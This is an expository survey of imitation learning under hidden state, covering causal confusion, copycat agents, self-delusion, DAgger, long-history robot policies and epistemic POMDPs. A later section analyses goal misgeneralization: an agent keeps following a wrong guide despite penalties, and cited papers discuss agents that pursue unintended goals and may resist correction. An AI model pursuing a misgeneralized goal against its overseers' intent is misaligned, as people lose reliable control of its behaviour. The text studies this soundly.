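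Besides averaging, another difficulty is that a teacher that knows everything has no reason to gather information. In the tiger problem, such a teacher would open the safe door at once and never listen. A student that copied how often the teacher opens each door would choose at random and do far worse than one that listened first. A larger memory would not help, because a student that never listens has no information about where the tiger is.

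ANYmal's student policy has a similar weakness. Miki and colleagues say it may step off a narrow ledge or a stepping stone, because the map has no data for areas the robot can't see and the policy acts as if the ground continues there. They suggest making the policy's uncertainty explicit, so that the robot could feel for the ground with a foot. But a teacher with a perfect map never needs to do this, so the student is unlikely to learn it by imitation alone.

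One remedy is to keep training the student with reward after it has imitated the teacher. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) instead removes the private information from the teacher's input, so the teacher has to find behaviour the student can copy. The teacher then loses some of the advantage of private information, which helps it learn faster and perform better. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), which trains a robot to retrieve objects from clutter, gives the student more information. The system simulates a plan from the full initial scene before the robot moves, and the student uses this plan along with a recurrent memory of what it has seen since.

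### Physics outside the training range

Domain randomization is limited because the belief update multiplies existing probabilities by new evidence, so a value of λ that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose training varied friction between 0.1 and 1.25, as in *CARO* (2026), and the robot steps onto a surface with a friction of 0.05. A belief based on the training range could only settle near 0.1, so the robot would expect more grip than it has, however much evidence it collected.

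A neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly, so it may cope with some conditions outside its training range. The Rubik's cube hand could still complete several moves with a rubber glove on or with some of its fingers tied together, although Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how much worse it did. But the 2018 hand failed to turn a ball more than a few times in a row. OpenAI suggested this might be partly because it had not varied the simulator's settings for rolling.

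Engineers also can't vary an effect that their simulator doesn't contain. To compensate, Akkaya and colleagues used small networks to alter the hand's movements and push the cube, and gave these networks new random weights at the start of every episode. In simulated tests, this prepared the policy better than opponents trained to disrupt it, which Akkaya and colleagues attribute to more varied disturbances.

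*CARO* tests for this limit. It trains every method on flat ground with the same randomization ranges, then adds loads and moves the simulated robots to slopes, waves and stepping stones. Because the ranges are equal, any difference in performance should reflect how each method adapts rather than how much variety it had in training. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) proposes adapting the policy to the real robot using a learned model of its dynamics. This could help with physics that the original ranges missed, but the robot must first collect some experience under the new conditions.

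## When a record of past actions misleads an imitating agent

Miki and colleagues' walking robot learned to copy a teacher while its own movements determined which situations it met next. Imitation learning often relies only on recordings. In behavioural cloning, its simplest form, engineers record an expert and train a network to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation or history. The expert may be a human driver or a program that sees more than the network does. The network doesn't act until training is over.

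A network with memory usually imitates at least as well as a memoryless one on recorded data, because a history contains everything in the latest observation and more. But it sometimes performs much worse than the memoryless network when it chooses the actions itself.

### Better predictions, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to imitate a driver from camera images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking very well from this light, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. The car drives better with the dashboard covered, even though the network then has less information.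 This error is called causal confusion because the network mistakes an effect of braking for its cause.

A record of the car's own movement can have the same effect as the light. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang, Devin and colleagues trained two identical networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both networks saw the scene from above, and one also received the car's past positions.

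| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove about half as far as the network without it. The spreads are wide, and the collision counts alone would be weak evidence, but the network with the history did worse on all three driving measures.

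De Haan and colleagues ran a more controlled test on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. A perfect imitator could have ignored the number. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, they had lower error on demonstrations held back from training but scored worse in play.

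The current speed of a car is also a trace of past actions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in the CARLA driving simulator from one camera image and the current speed. These networks had no memory vector, but their speed input indicated whether the car had been braking. In the recordings, a stopped car almost always stays stopped at the next time step, because it is waiting for a light or another car. The networks learned to associate standing still with not accelerating, and some cars that stopped never started again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

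More training data could make the inertia problem worse. In an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, a network trained on 10 hours of driving reached its destination in 90.7% of episodes and ran out of time in 4.0%. With 100 hours, it reached its destination in only 55.3% and ran out of time in 42.0%, including episodes in which the car stopped for good. On the same streets in familiar weather, however, success rose from 66.0% with 10 hours to 72.3% with 100. Success also varied a lot between networks trained on the same data, but when Codevilla and colleagues trained four networks on each amount of data, the inertia problem again became more common as the data grew.

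They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues for how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead, and to rely less on the speed reading. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still stopped and did not start again.

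### Copycat agents

Suppose a recording contains 30 seconds of waiting at a red light and 30 seconds of driving after it turns green, in steps of a tenth of a second. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one of the 600 steps, so training rewards it, even though a car that follows it never leaves the light.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call such imitators copycats. They expected the problem wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the history reveals them. To test this, they trained imitators to control six simulated robots from joint positions alone. Two successive observations give the missing velocities, but they also reveal roughly what the expert has just done. The table shows mean returns over five training runs. The last two columns are for a remedy that hides the previous action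 and for DAgger, which collects more answers from the expert; both are explained below.

| Robot | Expert | One observation | Two stacked | Recurrent network | Previous action hidden | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2348 | 1300 | 1750 | −311 | 2150 | 2240 |
| Hopper | 1780 | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1086 | 1120 |
| Humanoid | 4963 | 587 | 565 | 367 | 671 | 812 |
| Reacher | −10 | −79 | −64 | −75 | −54 | −15 |
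| Walker2d | 2428 | 363 | 592 | 190 | 1296 | 2170 |
| HalfCheetah | 1336 | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1250 | 1270 |

History had mixed effects here. Imitators given two stacked observations outperformed those given one on five of the six robots, as expected when velocities are hidden, but most remained far below the expert. The recurrent network did worse than the memoryless one on Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d.

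Wen and colleagues checked whether the imitators were copying past actions by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the actions of the imitators with stacked observations were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started to run.

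### A choice mistaken for evidence

Copying can be a problem that better data would fix, but it can also come from a mistake in reasoning. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) isolates the mistake with an example of two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The imitator has watched the expert many times but doesn't know where the prize is now.

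Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that is chosen. For someone who watches the expert choose box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The expert would have chosen box 1 only if the prize were there, so its choice is conclusive evidence of where the prize is. The imitator has no information, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, its belief that the prize is in box 1 jumps from 0.5 to 1 before it has opened anything. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

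The error is in the first factor. The imitator picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

In the mathematics of cause and effect, do(a = 1) means the agent sets the action itself, which cuts the usual link between the action and its causes. Statisticians call the first calculation conditioning on the action and the second intervening. After an intervention, the belief stays at 0.5 until the box is open. Seeing a prize then raises it to 1, and seeing a frog lowers it to 0.

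Over a longer history, the two beliefs about a fixed hidden fact θ are

conditioning: b(θ) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ π*(aᵢ | θ) · P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ)

intervening: b(θ) ∝ P(θ) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ)

where π* is the expert's policy and Π multiplies the terms for all steps so far. The only difference is the factor π*(aᵢ | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action. The belief update for POMDPs contains no such factor, so it already treats actions as interventions. Behavioural cloning brings the factor back in. In the recordings, the expert really did take every past action, so a network that predicts the next one as well as possible has to use the earlier ones as evidence of what the expert knew.

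The extra factor can outweigh what the agent observes. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries a machine at random and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own choice, the hypothesis that this machine is the best has weight 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the corresponding weight for each other machine is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Its belief that this machine is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and a second failure on the same machine would raise it to 0.5. If it instead treats its choice as an intervention, that belief falls to about 0.08 after the first failure.

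In one example run of 20 rounds, an agent that conditioned on its actions never played the best machine. It chose the same wrong one 19 times and won five rounds in all. In a second run, such an agent also settled on a wrong machine, and in a third it happened to find the best one. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end. These six runs only illustrate the calculation, which doesn't depend on them.

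The stopped cars in CARLA probably failed for a different reason. If a traffic light is visible in the image, the network's input includes the reason the expert braked, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The network went wrong because speed was an easier clue to use than the light. Recordings of cars that had stopped for no reason and then pulled away could teach it to use the light. But if the expert brakes for a pedestrian the camera can't see, even a perfect predictor of the recordings would treat its own accidental braking as evidence of a pedestrian. According to Ortega and colleagues, this second error can't be removed with more data or a larger network, though it becomes negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact well enough.

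### Hiding the previous action

The most direct remedy is to keep past actions out of the network's features. Wen and colleagues did this with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the previous action from the imitator's features. Training rewards the imitator for predicting the expert's next action and for making the adversary's predictions less accurate. But the previous action often helps predict the next, so removing every trace of it would also remove information the imitator needs. The adversary therefore also receives the expert's next action as an input. This already gives it any information the two actions share, so removing that information from the features would not make its predictions less accurate.

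On Hopper, a version with only the adversary predicted the expert's actions with about ten times the error of the ordinary imitator with stacked observations (0.0095 against 0.0009), but its return was more than twice as high (683 against 293). The full method, which also limits the total information in the features, did even better. It helped much less when the robots learned from images, a problem Wen and colleagues left open.

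De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that led to the best behaviour. This requires each input number to be either a real cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it. Performance fell when they mixed the inputs of a hill-climbing task so that each number combined causes with irrelevant information. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which inputs to hide by varying the system's starting state, so they need neither an expert to question nor a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on only two simple control tasks.

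Hiding past actions also fails in the slot machine example, because the agent can learn nothing from a win unless it remembers which machine it played. The correct belief leaves out only π*(aᵢ | θ) and still uses the action in P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ), but an agent that forgets the action can calculate neither term.

### Asking the expert

DAgger, a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. If the learner has stopped at a green light, the expert says to accelerate. The original recordings may contain no example of a car starting from a standstill when the light is already green.

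The same idea can correct self-delusion. If the learner puts its hand on box 1 and an expert who knows the answer then says which box to open, the expert will name each box half the time over many rounds. The learner therefore finds out that the position of its own hand doesn't predict where the prize is. In recordings of the expert, by contrast, the prize is always in box 1 when the expert's hand is on box 1. Ortega and colleagues call their version counterfactual teaching, because the agent learns from the action the expert would have taken, while the history continues with the agent's own action.

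They also explain why recordings can't replace the expert. If the learner chooses box 2 where the recorded expert chose box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different box in that recording. This is true even if the data contain every possible sequence.

DAgger needs an expert it can query. In Wen and colleagues' table, it came close to the expert's score on four of the six robots with 1,000 queries. On Humanoid, it scored 812 with 500,000 queries, compared with the expert's 4,963. De Haan and colleagues add that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a partly trained car gets into.

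### When interaction repairs the error

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks where a hidden fact, such as which slot machine is best, stays fixed for the whole episode and affects the expert's actions. Its theorem requires two conditions, even when the learner has an expert available. First, the history must eventually reveal enough about the hidden fact for the learner to act as the expert would. Second, the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes, so there must be a limit on H, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

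For very long episodes, the learner's average shortfall per step is then at most

- ε · H if it learns from expert answers in situations it has reached itself, where ε is its remaining error late in the episode
- ε′ if it acts and matches the rewards that the expert collects, where ε′ is the remaining mismatch
- the sum of its errors over all steps if it learns only from recordings.

If the late errors vanish, the first two limits go to zero, but the third still includes every error from the beginning of the episode. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems, early mistakes keep hurting a cloned learner's performance even if its error on the expert's histories eventually disappears.

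They tested this on five slot machines with noisy feedback about whether each choice was right. After 2,000 steps, the interactive learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The cloned learner matched the expert at some noise levels and failed completely at others that were only slightly different. Where it failed, it repeated its first random choice and was right a fifth of the time.

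A single failed attempt shows where this sensitivity comes from. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four machines. If the feedback is right 90% of the time, a negative signal gives the chosen machine a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and each alternative 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225, so the learner assigns a higher probability to its bad choice than before. If the feedback is right 99% of the time, the weights are 0.009 and about 0.025, and that probability falls. A less reliable expert makes cloning safer because its actions are weaker evidence.

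Swamy and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed. Giving a learner trained by behavioral cloning the last five steps of history lowered its average return. A learner trained with DAgger showed no such decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it.

The theorem guarantees only a good average over a long episode. A few bad pulls matter little to a slot machine player, but a car may crash on its first mistake. If H is very large, even a small remaining error can cause a large loss.

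### Why reward exposes the mistake

The deluded imitator with the two boxes looks perfect on recordings, because it predicts a prize after every choice and the expert always finds one. An agent that learns from reward has to open the boxes itself. If a prize is worth +1 and a frog −1, a prediction of +1 is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. Predicting 0 would halve that error, so Q-learning moves the prediction towards 0.

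Reward also changes how much a mistake counts. Failing to accelerate at the traffic light is one error in 600 for the cloned car, but a car that earns its reward at the destination would lose its entire reward. This helps explain why the reinforcement learning agents in earlier sections could use their past actions safely. Kiram and colleagues' chemotherapy agent, for instance, received its previous doses as inputs, but its own policy had chosen those doses, and its reward depended on what happened to the patient.

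De Haan and colleagues chose among subsets of inputs by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the total reward per episode. They found the right inputs after tens of episodes on the hill-climbing task and Hopper. They also tested GAIL, which lets the learner act and, without access to the true reward, trains it until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's. Adding the previous action to the inputs made no significant difference to GAIL on Hopper, but GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes there and never did better than chance on the Atari games.

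An agent can discover its mistake by acting only if it sometimes tries something else. A car that never pulls away will not learn that pulling away earns more reward, so it needs some random exploration, which is hard to allow on a public road. Robots that handle objects have the same difficulty, and many still learn from recordings of people operating them remotely.

### Long histories in robot imitation

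In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that diffusion policies, a recent kind of robot policy, make too little use of the past rather than copying it too much. These policies start from random numbers and gradually turn them into a sequence of actions. The paper compares them with older networks that output a single best action. As in Wen and colleagues' test, the older networks' actions were easier to predict from past actions than the expert's. The diffusion policies' actions were roughly 10 to 100 times harder to predict. Some of the difference may be noise, since a diffusion policy draws its actions at random.

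Torne and colleagues' remedy is nearly the opposite of Wen and colleagues'. They require the policy to output its past actions along with the future ones, which forces it to retain them. In one simulated task, a robot must put a part on a peg and take it off twice before leaving it there, so it has to remember how many times it has done this. Across ten simulated and real tasks, they report that success rates tripled on average compared with other long-history policies.

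A robot can also keep an accurate count when given the expert's recordings but lose count during its own attempts. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed every time. A probe could read the number of buttons pressed from the policy's features when the histories came from the expert. On the robot's own attempts, the probe's error was 7.2 times as high for a policy that predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high for one that predicted 50.

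Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the features directly to contain the correct count, which the task requires. The count became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. This may be because experts press buttons at a steady pace, so elapsed time is a good substitute for counting until the robot misses a button. The researchers attribute the failure more generally to the data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-perfect demonstrations cover very few of them.

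Their own policy sees only a few key images from the past, such as the moment of each button press, which a separate vision-language model picks out. The policy then gets nearly the same input whether the robot missed a button twice or hit it on the first try. On four real tasks with a two-armed robot, they report success rates up to 70% higher than the best alternative. Someone still has to define the key moments for each task, and the policy can't use past information outside them.

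The two groups disagree about details that matter in practice. Torne and colleagues train the image-processing part of the network on short histories, then freeze it, and report no loss in performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing it hurt performance considerably, and that predicting past actions helped only on some tasks. They used different tasks, so both may be right. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) examines how such design choices matter as the history grows to 80 steps, but it covers only the continuous recent past, not events from long ago.

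## An agent with memory that keeps following the wrong guide

Behavioural cloning goes wrong partly because the network never acts while it learns. An agent that learns from reward does act while it learns, but it can still copy a bad guide. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent to watch a guide take a rewarding route and to repeat the route after the guide disappeared. The agent remembers the route using an LSTM. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired this agent with a guide that always went the wrong way, and the agent kept following the guide despite repeated penalties.

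### Coloured spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves through a simulated square of bumpy ground, with obstacles to walk around, jump over or crouch under. Coloured spheres stand at random places. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random order for visiting them, which forms a loop that the agent can repeat until time runs out. The agent may go round the loop in either direction. The first sphere it enters always gives a reward of +1. After that, the next sphere in the loop gives +1 and a wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent carries on as if the sphere it has just entered were its first.

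The order of the spheres is hidden state and stays fixed for the whole episode. Four spheres allow 3 loops and five allow 12, so a blind guess is usually wrong. The agent can find the right loop by trial and error or by watching the guide, a program with access to the order.

The agent senses its surroundings with 196 rays. Each ray reports the type and distance of the first object it hits, and the colour if the object is a sphere. Whether the agent also observes its reward matters because the penalties are its only direct evidence that a guide is wrong. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of Bhoopchand and colleagues' work, states that the agent observes its own reward, and Shah and colleagues list past reward among its observations. In the later version, Bhoopchand and colleagues write that the trained agent relies solely on its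 rays, but they are contrasting the rays with the guide's exact position, which only the training program uses.

The observations go into an LSTM with 512 units, whose output feeds an actor and a critic. Episodes last 1,800 steps, and training passes the error back through 800. The guide appears and disappears at random during an episode, so remembering the route helps the agent. An extra loss trains the LSTM to keep track of where the guide is. Automatic domain randomization, the method used to train the Rubik's cube hand, gradually makes the worlds larger and rougher. It also varies the guide's speed and how often it disappears, but the guide always follows the correct order.

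To decide when to make the worlds harder, the program measures how much the agent gains from the guide:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the guide's score. A_full is the agent's score when the guide is present throughout, A_solo is its score without a guide, and A_half is its score when the guide leaves halfway through. CT is about 0 for an agent that ignores the guide, 0.75 for one that follows but forgets, and 1 for one that follows and remembers.

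Keeping CT high also kept the agent dependent on the guide. In a small, flat world that never got harder, the agent first learned to follow the guide, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the guide. It tried spheres, worked out the loop from the results and went round it more efficiently than the guide. Its score kept rising while CT fell towards 0. With automatic domain randomization, the worlds became harder whenever CT was high enough, and CT stayed between about 0.75 and 0.85. The agent that Shah and colleagues tested was trained in this second way and could not solve the task without a guide.

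### What the agent remembers

When Bhoopchand and colleagues replaced the LSTM with an equally large network without recurrent connections, the average score over ten training runs was zero. Agents trained without the loss for the guide's position also scored zero. So did agents trained without a guide, because they learned to stay away from the spheres.

The memoryless agent's score of zero is a little surprising, because following a visible guide should take little memory. The result shows that the agent could not learn this task without memory, but it doesn't show what a successful agent uses its memory for. Removing the guide after training gives better evidence of that. An agent that had always had a guide in training stopped scoring when the guide was removed, while the full agent kept scoring well for several periods of 900 steps, well beyond the length of its training episodes.

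The agent also copies what the guide does, rather than just behaving differently when the guide is present. Both directions round the loop earn the same reward, but in 1,000 trials every complete, correct loop the agent made went in the direction the guide had shown.

According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent could work out and remember the order of the spheres even with up to 30% noise in the guide's movements, although it had never trained with a noisy guide. But a noisy guide still mostly heads for the right spheres, so it makes sense to ignore its mistakes.

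### A guide that is always wrong

Shah and colleagues replaced the guide with an "anti-expert", which always goes to an incorrect sphere next. They tested the agent in worlds 32 metres across, with obstacles and five spheres, and ran 100 random seeds for each type of guide. The anti-expert stayed visible throughout. The agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent that acts at random.

An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a return of 0 or 1. An agent that follows the wrong guide gets +1 for the first sphere and −1 for every sphere after that, so its return is 2 − k after k spheres, or −18 after twenty.

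The agent needs considerable skill to lose this much. Shah and colleagues contrast the result with a test in which they turned the agent's observations upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the wrong guide, it still found its way around obstacles and reached one sphere after another.

An agent could work out the right order quickly from the penalties. Suppose the correct loop is A, B, C, D, E, and the guide visits A, C, E, B, D. The −1 at C shows that A and C are not neighbours in the loop, which rules out 6 of the 12 possible loops. The −1 at E leaves only two, and the −1 at B leaves only the correct one. By then the agent has a return of −2. If it now switched to the correct loop, its return after twenty spheres would be +14, compared with −18 if it kept following the guide. A less systematic agent would need longer to find the correct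 loop, but it could still stop following the guide.

Two other tests show how persistent the copying is. In one, the guide demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. In the other, which appears only in the 2022 version, the guide took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed the guide onto the wrong route, even though it had just been collecting rewards on the correct one. The papers illustrate each test with a single episode, so they don't show how often the agent behaves this way.

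### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. They define it as a case in which a model could achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but acts in a way that fits another goal that was also consistent with its behaviour in training. Here the intended goal is to visit the rewarding spheres, and the other goal is to imitate the demonstration. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as every guide is right.

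The definition describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal, so it leaves open why the agent follows the wrong guide. The agent may have learned to value following for its own sake. Or it may still be after the reward, but have learned from training that guides are reliable. It would then wrongly believe that the guide's route was the hidden order. Bhoopchand and colleagues find the failure unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect guides, which fits either explanation.

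The difference affects how to repair the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar distinction for agents that plan with a model of the world. It argues that a model that better predicts the results of actions would probably make such an agent more competent in new situations. But if the part of the agent that judges outcomes is biased, greater competence only helps it pursue the wrong goal.

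A wrong belief can't just be a strong but reasonable trust in guides. Suppose the agent starts out 99.9% sure that its guide is reliable. A reliable guide still leads to a penalty at 2% of spheres, because the agent sometimes blunders into the wrong one, while a wrong guide leads to a penalty every time after the first sphere. After one penalty, the belief that the guide is reliable is

0.999 × 0.02 / (0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.95

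The agent's probability that the guide is right falls to 0.29 after two penalties and below 0.01 after three. These numbers are made up and assume that the blunders are independent, but even a very trusting agent should change its mind within a few spheres. To keep following, it would have to give wrong guides a probability of practically zero, or fail to treat penalties as evidence about the guide. Training never included a wrong guide, so the network had no reason to learn that penalties could be such evidence.

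The agent may also have lacked the skill to search for the order by itself, since it couldn't solve the task without a guide. That alone doesn't explain why it kept following, because standing still would have brought no penalty.

The two single episodes support different explanations. In one, the agent follows the guide off the correct route after 900 steps on it. This looks more like a wrong goal. The order never changed within an episode in training, so an agent that wants reward and remembers the order should ignore the guide. In the other, the agent repeats a wrong route after the guide has gone. A goal of following the guide can't explain this, but a false belief about the order easily can. So can a broader goal of repeating whatever route the guide has shown, which is close to how Shah and colleagues describe it.

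### Tests that could tell them apart

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a variety of guides, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Enough of this training should teach an agent of either kind to stop following bad guides, because following them lowers its reward. So we can't tell from the final score which explanation was right for the original agent.

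Training with only a few bad guides is more informative. If the agent holds a wrong belief, it should learn even from rare bad guides that a guide can be wrong. It should then follow a new guide at first and leave after some penalties, and it should leave sooner the more common bad guides were in training. If the agent has the wrong goal, following still earns reward on average while most guides are good, so training is less likely to replace that goal. The agent might then keep following whatever the penalties, until bad guides become common enough in training that following loses reward on average. This second prediction is less certain, because the agent could also learn early in training to stop when penalized.

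Probing the memory vector would help more. If the agent has a wrong belief about the order, its memory should contain the guide's loop, and its critic should keep predicting a good return just before each wrong sphere. If a probe could instead read the correct loop while the agent was following the wrong guide, and the critic predicted a loss, the agent would be acting against its own information. The critic's predictions may be unreliable with a bad guide, though, because it too was trained only with good ones.

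The strongest test would be to replace the loop stored in the agent's memory with the correct one while the wrong guide is still in view. An agent that pursues reward and relies on its memory should then leave the guide, while one whose goal is to follow should stay with it. The correct-then-wrong episode is a rough version of this test, but the agent's path alone doesn't show how well it had stored the correct loop.

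Bhoopchand and colleagues did probe the memory, but for other facts. They found a unit that indicates whether the guide is present, and another that is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere gives a reward. Others of the 512 units may respond to reward, so the second unit alone doesn't show that the agent ignores its penalties.

An experiment with a simpler game, CoinRun, shows how much varied training can achieve. The agent has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level, while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with an LSTM on these levels, then moved the coin to the middle. The agent usually ran past it to the end. It scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably touching the coin only by chance. When they trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the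 agents learned to collect it wherever it was. These results are averages over ten training runs.

A little variety was enough in CoinRun because the designers knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate every kind of variety an agent will need. We also can't tell from this success whether the original agent had the goal of reaching the end or had learned that rewards are at the end.

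Later papers still describe such failures in terms of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to explain how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Shah and colleagues in arguing that an agent given a benign goal will not reliably do what people meant. The wrong-guide experiment supports that claim about behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would resist correction. An agent that merely believes its guide might stop following it once the agent learned to use evidence that the guide is wrong.

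### When the rules of a new level are hidden

An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces hidden state even if its sensors show it everything, because it doesn't know which rules apply there. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the zoos where it trains, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

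The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the problem is fully observable in the usual sense, but the robot is uncertain how to interpret the map. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than limited sensors.

Its state is a pair (M, s). M is a complete set of rules that fits the training data D, and s is the ordinary state. At the start of an episode, the environment draws M from the probabilities P(M | D), and M then stays fixed. The agent observes s but not M. If J(π, M) is the expected return of policy π under the rules M, the policy's expected return after training is

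J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J(π, M)

This equality holds if the original probabilities of the rules were right. A policy that is optimal in every training level may still have a low J(π), because training levels don't show what it does where the possible rules disagree.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. An agent can learn to name the training pictures correctly on the first guess, so the optimal policy for those pictures gives the same answer every time it sees a given picture. When a DQN trained on this game named a new picture wrongly, it repeated that answer at every step.

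Suppose the training data leave four possibilities for a new picture: a shirt with probability 0.64, a coat and a pullover with 0.16 each, and a dress with 0.04. With at most 20 guesses, the expected losses are:

| Rule | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 7.2 |
| Pick one of the four at random each time | about 3.0 |
| Best memoryless rule | about 2.2 |
| Try the labels in order of probability, without repeats | 0.6 |

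The agent that always says "shirt" is wrong 36% of the time, and then it loses all 20 points. A memoryless agent does better by choosing at random, even though this makes its first guess less likely to be right. If it picks label i with probability πᵢ, it needs 1/πᵢ guesses on average when i is correct. Without the limit of 20 guesses, the expected number is Σ pᵢ/πᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that i is correct. This sum is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. Here that means saying "shirt" 44% of the time, "coat" and "pullover" 22% each, and "dress" 11%.

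An agent with memory can rule out each label that has failed, which cuts the expected loss to 0.6. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, an agent that did this outperformed the DQN on new pictures, as did one that guessed at random after its first mistake. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, so the training score did not favor the two better strategies.

The best policy may even take actions that would be a mistake if the agent knew the rules, whatever they were, just as listening in the tiger problem is wasteful for an agent that knows where the tiger is. Training on levels whose answers the network can memorize therefore does little to teach it to gather information.

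Both the agent with the wrong guide and the DQN that keeps saying "shirt" repeat a mistake after being penalized for it. The DQN has no memory in which to record failed guesses. The sphere-visiting agent has memory and receives its penalties as inputs, so it could learn to rule out choices that failed, but training never made this useful when a guide was present.

The comparison is limited because the new pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, whereas training excluded guides that are always wrong. The epistemic POMDP includes such guides only if the prior allows for them. If it doesn't, following the guide is optimal in theory too, and the mistake is the assumption that guides are never wrong.

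Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP, a method to make agents more cautious in new levels. It trains several policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels, and penalizes them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any individual policy gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action that only one policy favours therefore remains possible.

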